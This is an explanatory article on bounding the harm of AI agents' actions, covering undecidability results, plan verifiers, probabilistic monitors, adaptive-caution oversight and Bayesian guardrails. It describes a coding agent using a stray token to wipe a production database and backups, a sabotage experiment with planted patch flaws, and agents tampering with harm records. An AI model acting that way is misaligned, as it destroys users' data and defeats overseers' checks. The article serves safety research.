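The *frame problem* is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for how painting an object changes its colour and one for how moving it changes its position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, classical logic can't establish from these rules that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. Stating every non-effect separately takes almost M × N extra rules for M actions and N properties. For an agent with 50 tools acting on an account with 1,000 properties, that is nearly 50,000 rules such as "sending an email does not delete a volume".

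Researchers largely solved this technical problem by assuming that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical planning makes the same assumption. This keeps the description short, but the planner then treats any unlisted effect as nonexistent.

Indirect effects are easy to miss, and accounting for them is called the *ramification problem*. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard also moves any spoon in the cup. Similarly, an agent that deletes a former employee's user account may stop a nightly backup that ran under that account.

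The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. For example, a planner that knows only that a volume has a snapshot would classify deleting the volume as reversible, but an agent that later tried to restore it would fail if someone had deleted the encryption key.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor broadened the frame problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by asking how a robot could ever know that it had finished revising its beliefs after an action. It can't check everything, so it has to check what is relevant, but relevance depends on the task. Taking out the cup matters to a tea-making robot because it can now fill the cup, and to a cleaning robot because the shelf is now clear. One answer is that people also overlook consequences and manage well enough, but Fodor replied that this doesn't explain where to stop looking.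 Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards such objections as only superficially related to the original technical problem, but they do describe a difficulty for anyone reviewing a plan. A language model can forecast an action's effects without a list of rules, but it still has to pick out the few that matter, and only experiments can show how well it does this.

### Programs that no procedure can predict

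In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure can exist. The question of whether a program will finish is called the *halting problem*, and computer scientists call a question *undecidable* if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

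*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to predicting harm. Given any program, one can build another that runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if the original finishes, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program will do harm would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem (1953) is more general. It shows that any question about a program's input-output behaviour is undecidable if the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others.

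An agent's safety can be undecidable because of the tools it uses, even if its own decisions are simple. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) describe an agent that has a computer run one program and, if that program returns a result, run a dangerous one. The agent is dangerous exactly when the first program finishes, and the halting problem shows that no algorithm can decide this for every program. They also prove that any checker that always answers "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong about some agent, by constructing an agent that runs the checker on its own description and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

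Franco and Gershenson add that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In the storage account, one agent might delete a volume only if a snapshot of it exists, while another deletes a snapshot only if the volume is live. Either agent is harmless alone, but if both make their checks before either deletes anything, they delete both the volume and the snapshot, and the data is lost.

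### How far the limit applies to agents

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their proof, stating in the abstract of the published version that "total containment" is impossible in principle. They assume that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds, could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Predicting whether it will do harm would then require predicting what arbitrary programs do.

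*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes this on the grounds that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. It is easy to predict what a program that prints one sentence and stops will do, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response adds that designers could build even a highly capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, but concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

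The reply is correct about the theorem, and the five calls in the storage plan pose no halting problem. But its suggestion about design doesn't describe an agent with a command line, which can write and run any code. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected restrictions on programs because they thought a machine restricted in this way couldn't help with problems such as epidemics or climate change. Their proof doesn't support this claim about usefulness, and many routine tasks need only a short list of tools.

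*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) raises a different objection, which is that Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend on a program's outputs. Fox considers a program that writes a secret into its memory, erases it and then gives the same output as a harmless program. If "contained" means never exposing the secret even in memory, only the harmless program is contained, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox accepts that the theorem does apply if only outputs count, and suspects that containment is undecidable even under the stricter definition. The objection is little help to someone reviewing a plan, because removing one proof of impossibility doesn't provide a way to check the plan.

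Another response is to build systems that always stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, observe that a neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. Someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits, but this quickly becomes infeasible as L grows. Running the network in an agent loop removes the guarantee that it stops, but limiting the number of steps restores that guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this works for one finite system at a time. No algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems, and an AI that modifies itself may become a different system after the check. An operator reviewing one plan for one account needs an answer for only one system, but must check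 again if the agent gains new tools or rewrites its own instructions.

### Plans that a program can check

The theorems rule out a checker that takes every program as input, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker can still be useful if it lacks one of these properties.

One approach is to restrict the programs an agent can write. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to write its plan in a small language made up of states, tool calls and conditions for moving between states. Every tool has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. In the paper's airline example, the agent may cancel a booking only if the booking is less than 24 hours old and the agent has verified that no flight has been flown. A draft plan checks the booking's age but not whether any flight has been flown, so a verifier rejects it before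 the agent calls any tool. A monitor then checks each call as an approved plan runs, because the agent may depart from the plan.

He and colleagues report that runs on 207 tasks with four models never broke a rule, while the best alternative reached 93% compliance. The perfect score largely follows from the design, since the monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. The score covers only the rules and contracts that a language model drafted and the researchers validated by hand. In the storage case, without a rule about last copies, the verifier would approve the plan that destroys the archive even if every contract were accurate.

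Limiting the number of steps makes prediction possible in principle, but it can still take a lot of computation. Franco and Gershenson find that deciding whether an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete when its context and running time are bounded, which puts it in the same complexity class as checking whether an action is reversible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. It puts software repair tasks at more than 100 actions and autonomous research at more than 500. The number of states to check grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The survey suggests verifying only critical sequences of actions, such as a chain of file deletions, but this requires knowing in advance which actions are critical.

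A checker can also return "unknown", and a gate can block any program that gets that result. Such a conservative checker never has to approve a program it can't analyse, so the self-contradicting programs in the proofs do no damage. But some harmless work is blocked too. A gate that blocks every script the checker can't fully analyse may block most of what a coding agent writes, and people who find it a nuisance may switch it off.

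### How errors build up

Most forecasts come from learned models that are only approximately right. If a model forecasts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 100-step forecast has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right at every step.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
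| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands which account it is working in may get nearly every step wrong, so errors can cluster in some forecasts and be rare in others. For the same average accuracy, this clustering makes a perfect forecast more common than the table suggests. Early errors can also cause later ones, because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state. Many errors don't matter, such as a wrong timestamp in a log.

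Reinforcement learning has a more general bound, often called the simulation lemma. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states differs from the true probability by at most ε. Now imagine the model and the real environment running side by side under the same policy. They can be paired so that, at each step, they stay together with a probability of at least 1 − ε. An event such as the loss of an archive can happen in one and not the other only if the two have separated at some point. After H steps, the predicted probability of the event is therefore wrong by at most:

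1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ H × ε

If ε is 0.001, the predicted probability of losing data within 100 steps is off by less than 0.1. If ε is 0.01, the error could be as large as 0.63, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

Errors in the total reward can grow faster. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the prediction for step t is wrong by at most t × ε, so the total over H steps is wrong by at most ε × H(H + 1)/2. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples this bound, because an early divergence between the predicted and actual runs can affect every reward that follows. If rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step and there is no fixed end, the bound is γε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 9.9 out of a possible total of 100.

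These bounds apply only if the model's error is at most ε in every state the agent might visit, and average accuracy on past data doesn't guarantee that. A model that leaves out snapshots may predict most of an account's behaviour correctly and still be completely wrong about whether a restore will work. In that case ε is 1 and the bound allows any error.

### Observing and planning again

Instead of relying on one long forecast, an agent can forecast, take a step, observe the result and forecast again from there, which control engineers call model-predictive control. An error in predicting step 3 then doesn't spoil the forecasts for steps 4 to 100, because the agent replaces the predicted state with what it has observed. If the agent notices and repairs every mistake on a reversible step, only the irreversible steps need correct forecasts. If a 100-step plan has three irreversible steps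 and the agent forecasts each correctly 99% of the time, it has about a 97% chance of getting all three right.

Observing the result of an irreversible step comes too late to help. Irreversible steps may also be harder to forecast than average, because their consequences can extend far beyond the next observation. The agent needs a forecast that covers those consequences before it acts, and researchers have to measure a forecaster's risk recall at such horizons.

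Observation also has to reveal the mistake. An agent that checks only the storage bill after each deletion will see the bill fall as predicted and carry on with the plan.

### Hidden facts, chance and people

An agent usually sees only part of the state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, models this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and updates it after every observation. If 95 of every 100 unattached volumes are abandoned and the other five are in occasional use, an agent that sees only whether a volume is attached can at best predict a 5% chance that deleting one will cause harm. That prediction is correct on average, but deleting the finance archive is certain to cause a loss. The agent could improve its prediction by asking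 the owner, but not by using a larger model.

An agent's record may contain enough information for its task but not for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact needed to choose between safe actions. A model trained only to predict savings, for example, need not learn to distinguish an abandoned volume from the archive. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds that rare failures in physical systems may never appear in the training data.

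Chance limits prediction in a different way. More data can make a model more accurate, but even a perfect model could give only the probability that a connection will drop halfway through a particular transfer. The operator would still have to decide whether to accept that risk. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 2% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one such failure is about 18%.

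People react to what an agent does and to what they expect it to do. If staff learn that an agent deletes unattached volumes, they may protect all their old volumes by attaching them to idle machines. Being unattached then no longer identifies abandoned volumes, and a model trained on earlier data becomes wrong because the agent acted on its predictions. *World Models* lists this kind of feedback, known as reflexivity, among the fundamental bottlenecks for models of business and finance. Negotiations and public announcements can have the same problem, because other people's replies depend on what they think the agent is trying to achieve.

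### Planners that find their model's mistakes

A planner compares many possible actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result. That action may rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high. Suppose 20 plans would all save the same amount, and the model's estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $1,000. The plan with the highest estimate will appear, on average, almost $1,900 better than it is. Selection alone causes this overestimate, which decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*.

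The same mechanism can defeat a safety check. Suppose a model wrongly labels 1% of destructive actions as safe. A destructive action proposed without regard to the check then has a 1% chance of passing. But if a planner searches through 100 destructive shortcuts, and the model's errors are independent, the planner has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the model mislabels as safe. This can happen without any intent to do harm, because skipping a backup or an approval shortens a plan and so raises its score. A checker's accuracy on randomly chosen actions can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on the actions that a planner selects.

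One remedy is to make the planner pessimistic where its model is uncertain. *Towards Safe World Models* lists among its defences MOPO, which does this by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward that grows with the model's uncertainty. Developers often estimate this uncertainty by training several models and measuring how far they disagree. The estimate fails when all the models share the same gap. For the same reason, *Towards Safe World Models* holds that a model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system it evaluates. An attacker can also mislead a predictor by manipulating its data or observations.

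### Effects in the distant future

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can foresee most of an action's effects. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that even trivial acts change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so their effects spread over centuries and only a tiny share of them can be foreseen. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which acts are right. Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this is often harmless, because when there is no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable effects to be better than another's, a person can treat them as balancing out and compare only the foreseeable effects. The harder cases are those with specific reasons on both sides. Funding a health programme, for example, may change the size of a population, and there are arguments that the long-run effects of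 this would be good and arguments that they would be bad. Deleting an archive is normally one of the easier cases, so a reviewer can concentrate on who needs the data. Distributing a large charity's grants may be one of the harder ones, and a longer forecast wouldn't necessarily settle which allocation is best.

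## Upper bounds on harm that do not need a full forecast

An operator can sometimes approve a plan without a reliable forecast of its effects. An upper bound on harm may be enough if it shows that the worst possible outcome is tolerable, or that an intolerable one is sufficiently unlikely.

### Adding up an agent's reach

To work out an agent's reach, an analyst lists what the agent's credentials allow, how much it can spend, which computers and people it can contact and how fast it can act, then assumes that it uses all of this in the most damaging way. Suppose the company in the storage example has 400 volumes and gave its agent an administrator's credentials:

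| Access | Worst case | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete any volume or snapshot | The company loses all 400 volumes and every saved copy | Delete only volumes labeled "scratch", and no snapshots |
| Start any number of machines | A bill as large as the provider allows | A hard cap of $200 a day |
| Read all files and email anyone | Outsiders receive every file | Email only the company's own staff |
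| Make unlimited calls | All the damage happens before anyone looks | Five deletions an hour |

If someone checks on the agent every eight hours, these limits together allow it to delete at most 40 scratch volumes between checks. If all of them have snapshots, the company permanently loses only the changes made since those snapshots. Both bounds hold whether the agent misreads its instructions or an attacker takes control of it.

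The list must include access that nobody meant to give. For example, an agent that can change labels could mark the finance archive as scratch and then delete it. After a first pass, the analyst looks for credentials in files the agent can read and for programs that run code the agent can edit. The analyst adds any access these provide to the list and repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

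On 24 April 2026, a single command from a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A report in the AI Incident Database says the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, and found the access token it used in a file unrelated to its task. A list of the credentials that PocketOS had knowingly given the agent would not have included that token.

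One call did all the damage, so a limit on the number of calls would not have helped. IP Carrier's *Claude Opus 4.6 Cursor Agent Goes Rogue* (2026) quotes the company's founder, Jer Crane, who proposes tokens that work only for particular operations, environments and resources, and backups kept outside the volume they protect. Abdelwahab, on the blog of Railway, the company's cloud provider, notes that an agent may not know that production and staging are different when the provider's interface treats them alike, although people do. A token that works only in staging cannot be used to change production, whether or not the agent knows the difference.

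The worst case a customer calculates may be too pessimistic. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later recovered the data, but a customer can't count on a recovery its provider hasn't promised.

An operator can't reduce an agent's reach below what its job requires. A storage agent needs to be able to delete data, and people who receive an agent's emails may act on them with their own, wider access. Some harm therefore remains possible, and the operator needs a bound on how often it will happen.

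### What 1,000 harmless rehearsals show

Suppose the storage agent carries out 1,000 plans in a test account and none causes harm. If each plan independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. A higher p would make the result less likely, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm per plan. With n harmless test plans, the bound is roughly 3/n.

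At 10,000 plans a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 harmful plans every day. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 rehearsals are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one harmful plan a day would take about 30,000 harmless rehearsals, and to one a year about 11 million.

The rehearsals also have to be independent. If the 1,000 runs are 50 tasks repeated 20 times each, and the agent does the same thing every time it sees a task, they give only 50 independent results. The bound is then almost 6%, or nearly 600 harmful plans a day.

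The bound no longer applies if the mix of tasks changes, because p is an average over the mix in the rehearsals. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 rehearsals involved archives and that the agent destroys an archive in a quarter of such tasks. It would still have had about a 6% chance of completing all ten without harm. While archives make up 1% of the work, the overall rate of harm is 0.25%, which is within the bound. If the company then assigns the same agent to a project in which half the tasks involve archives, the rate rises to 12.5%, or 1,250 harmful plans a day.

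*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about self-driving cars. A million miles without a test driver intervening suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but only under the same operating conditions. The estimate could fail even on the same roads if human drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them.

### Estimating risk from the current state

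A rehearsal count assigns the same bound to every plan. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that estimates the risk from the agent's current state instead. The system, originally named Pro2Guard, uses a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. It works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety and defines which combinations are unsafe. For a household robot, they could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is one state of the model.
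2. A program records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. If 31 of 184 moves from one state lead to a particular next state, that move gets a probability of about 17%. The program can add one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible, so that rare moves don't get a probability of zero.
3. Software called a *probabilistic model checker* calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, starting from each state in the chain.
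4. As the agent works, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent, alerts a person or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

In the storage account, the states could be two copies of the data (volume and snapshot), one copy, no copies and job finished. Suppose past runs show that with two copies, the agent next deletes one 60% of the time and finishes the job 40% of the time. With one copy, it deletes that copy 10% of the time, makes a second one 20% of the time and finishes 70% of the time. If x is the risk of eventually losing the data when there are two copies and y is the risk when there is one, then:

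x = 0.6y

y = 0.1 + 0.2x

The solution is x ≈ 6.8% and y ≈ 11.4%. With θ = 0.9, the monitor allows a risk of up to 10%, so it lets the agent work while there are two copies and intervenes when only one is left, without needing the agent's plan.

Wang and colleagues first tested the monitor in seven traffic scenarios using Apollo, a driving system that does not rely on a language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but at that setting (θ = 0.7) the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. With θ = 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%. Only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms, but its warnings came at most 15.84 seconds ahead. In three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second ahead, and in one of these only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation.

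The second test used simulated household tasks and an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024:

| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent at the strict threshold was safer and more productive than stopping it at the looser one. But the monitor relied on the agent to act on the warning, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

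These results do not come with a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 recorded runs in the driving tests, and 530 to about 100,000 in the household tests, to be 95% confident that an estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. They used 30 per scenario or task to test, they say, whether the monitor is useful with limited data.

More runs would not correct a poor choice of states, such as one that leaves out snapshots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover such errors. The recorded runs also reflect the behaviour of one agent, so an operator who changes that agent's language model or instructions would need to collect new runs.

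### Adjusting caution after each loss

The driving results show how hard it is to choose a threshold in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting the agent's caution automatically whenever it causes harm. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and rates their usefulness, U. One option is always a *baseline action*, a₀, which the designer assumes to be harmless, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several overseers, which may be small language models or simple rules, also score each action. The impact score adds up how far these scores differ from the scores for the baseline action:

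Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ(s, a) is the score that overseer i gives to action a in state s. The formula has the same form as the attainable utility penalty, but the scores can measure anything. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ sets how cautious it is. It then observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1, and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

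The operator chooses the target rate of loss, α, and the size of the adjustments, η. If α is 5%, one full loss raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless actions cancel one full loss.

Overman and Bayati prove that this limits the average loss. Above some value of λ, written λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always takes the baseline action and causes no loss. As a result, λ can never rise above λ̄ + η. Since λ rises with every loss above the target rate, this ceiling also limits the total loss. After n decisions, starting from λ₀:

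average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

For example, if λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the last term is 11/n. With a 5% target, the average loss is at most 8.7% after 300 decisions and 5.1% after 10,000. Unlike the rehearsal bound, this one survives a change in the kind of task, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks. It does rest on other assumptions:

- The baseline action never causes a loss.
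- There are finitely many states and actions, and at least one overseer scores every other proposed action differently from the baseline action.
- The starting value λ₀ is no higher than λ̄ + η.
- The system observes the true loss immediately after each action.

If no overseer checks for snapshots, the overseers may all score deleting the last copy the same as doing nothing. The penalty is then zero, and no value of λ will prevent the deletion.

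Immediate feedback is also unrealistic for the storage archive, because the company might not notice its loss for three months. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D decisions adds D/n to the bound after n decisions. At 100 decisions a day, a 90-day delay is 9,000 decisions, so the added term only falls to 5 percentage points after 180,000 decisions, or almost five years. If the company never notices half its losses, the true rate could be twice the target.

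The main experiment used 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it received a secret instruction to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The baseline action was to use the quickest patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

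| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target, but keeping it there limited how many more issues the system solved. With a 5% target, the system gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points in solved issues that separate the quickest patches from the most thorough ones. When the share of sabotaged patches suddenly rose from 20% to 80%, the method chose flawed patches 6.1% of the time against a 5% target, compared with 18.2% for a voting system that also adjusted its threshold.

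The method also came close to its targets in a text adventure game, with violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%. A language model labeled which actions were ethical violations. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations by its labels, and only violations beyond this minimum counted as losses, so the baseline was harmless by definition.

Because λ falls after every harmless action, a system that has gone a long time without a loss becomes less cautious and may take more risks until the next one. This may be acceptable for mistakes that are easy to fix, but a company can't rely on repeated losses to calibrate the system when a single one could destroy its only financial archive. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions.

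### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

If a loss must not happen even once, a guardrail has to block actions based on what might be true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If every theory is equally plausible, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is an upper bound on the true probability. If some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail can ignore the sufficiently implausible ones.

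Each theory starts with a *prior* probability of being true, which the guardrail updates to a *posterior* probability as it receives data. Suppose it has three theories about the company's unattached volumes:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance that a deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all are abandoned | 80% | 1% |
| Some are in occasional use | 15% | 20% |
| Most hold archives | 5% | 90% |

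The average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, is 8.3%. But if the third theory is true, the real risk is more than ten times that.

Bengio and colleagues prove two bounds. The first assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its predicted chance of harm, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. In the example, the third theory has the largest product, so the bound is 90%. After enough data, this prediction is never lower than the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

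The second bound does not require independent observations, so it suits an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction k of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest prediction among the theories kept. With k = 0.1, the guardrail drops the archive theory and the bound is 20%. With k = 0.04, it keeps all three theories and the bound is 90%. The bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if k is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

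This condition makes the guardrail very cautious when there are many theories. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand and the operator wants 95% confidence, k must be below 0.00005. The guardrail then keeps many improbable theories, and the most alarming one determines the bound.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game with ten possible actions and 1,024 candidate rules for how actions lead to rewards. To represent a conflict between profit and safety, the game "exploded" if a reward was too high. With k close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With k close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the candidate rules' predictions. The true rule was always among the candidates, which might not be the case for a real guardrail.

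The game also shows how a limit on the risk of each action can fail over a long plan. Even a guardrail that used the true rule allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of one. Over the 25 steps of a full game, a 10% risk at each step gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Unrecorded harm poses another problem. As long as the records are accurate, the theory "this causes harm" and the theory "this causes recorded harm" predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. An agent could then make a harmful plan look harmless under the second theory by interfering with the records. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough k, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails. They suggest counting interference with the records as harm, so that the guardrail could block the first attempt.

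### Guaranteed safe AI and the need for a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader approach called *guaranteed safe AI*, which combines a world model with a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Soteria's checks on plans written in a restricted language follow a similar pattern. For the storage agent, the specification might require that every archive always have at least one restorable copy. The verifier would check this for every sequence of actions the agent could take, using a model of volumes, snapshots, encryption keys and retention rules.

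One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. This also applies to the Bayesian bounds, because their guarantees require the true theory to be among the candidates. If every candidate theory assumes that snapshots can always be restored, even the most pessimistic one will underestimate the risk when a snapshot's encryption key is missing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* aims to reduce this problem.

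The 2026 paper argues that agents should learn models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis, and should measure how far each model departs from the environment. It sets out a research programme rather than a finished system.

One reply to the objection from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the verifier's guarantee weakens as the chance of a modelling error builds up over the steps of a plan. But someone still has to justify the estimated error rate, and a good record of predictions is not enough. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

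Another reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an agent can reach a goal by observing results and adjusting, without being able to predict the side effects of its actions. The storage agent can lower the bill without knowing who uses the archive. Even if an AI did contain an accurate world model, people might not be able to inspect it.

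Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and explicit assumptions let a reviewer notice, for example, that a model leaves out encryption keys. However, some guarantees need far fewer assumptions than others. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest requiring the plan to be safe under every response in a range of possible human responses. For an agent that sends emails, this requirement might rule out almost every message if the range is wide enough to be trustworthy.

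Their examples of what engineers could achieve soon are much narrower, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. Guarantees like these limit what a system can reach, so they require a model of the machine but not of everything an agent might do with it. The model can still leave something out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

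## Tests of how well language models predict the results of actions

Verifiers, guardrails and planners often need to predict what an action will do. For agents that work through software, developers usually use a language model for this, because commands, web pages and tool responses are text or easy to turn into text. Researchers test these predictions by comparing them with the actual results.

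### From text prediction to world model

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that the same training works on records of agents, in which actions alternate with observations. The model becomes an agent if it learns to fill in the actions and a world model if it learns to fill in the observations. Ordinary text may give a model some implicit knowledge of what actions do, but training on interaction records can improve its predictions.

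The model's input has to describe the situation as well as the action. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the input consists of a description of the task, the available actions, some examples, the record so far and the latest action. It may also include the starting state, such as the installed software and free disk space. In one example, an agent runs a Python script. The world model infers that the script will use up the computer's memory and predicts an error message instead of the normal output.

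Some systems predict the whole next observation, while others describe only what changes. The strictest way to score a full prediction is exact match, which counts it as correct only if it is identical to the real response. A prediction then fails even if its only error is a timestamp that nobody could predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* instead uses a second language model to compare the prediction with the real output. This judge requires an exact match only for details that the predicting model can work out, such as the result of a calculation. It accepts a plausible answer for details that existed before the agent started, such as the version of an installed program.

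This leniency is reasonable for a simulator that generates practice tasks, but in a safety check it could hide the most important errors. For example, whether the finance archive has a second snapshot is a fact from before the run, so a plausible but false list of snapshots could get a high score.

### Early web agents that simulated their actions

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language models of the time could predict the result of a click on a website. They showed four models a web page, an action and two possible next pages, one real and one similar but wrong. On average, the models chose the real page 54.75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

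In a second test, the models had to pick the right action from ten candidates. GPT-4o was right 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the true result of every candidate. Even with accurate forecasts, GPT-4o made mistakes because it still had to judge which result served the user's goal.

Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so Chae and colleagues trained their world model to describe only the differences. A program lists the elements that an action adds, deletes or updates, and a language model turns the list into a short description, which becomes the training target. To choose an action, the agent proposes several, the world model describes the likely effect of each, and another model scores the predicted effects. This method improved the agent's choices on the WebArena and Mind2Web benchmarks without retraining the agent. It was 6.8 times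 as cost-efficient and 5.3 times as time-efficient as agents that try actions on the site and backtrack.

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, follows a similar loop. It filters out irrelevant candidates before simulating the rest, and a language model gives each simulated future a score of 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is going wrong. The agent takes the action with the best average score, looks at the real page and starts again. With GPT-4o as the world model, it completed more tasks on all three benchmarks:

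| Benchmark | Tasks | No simulation | WebDreamer | Trying actions and backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
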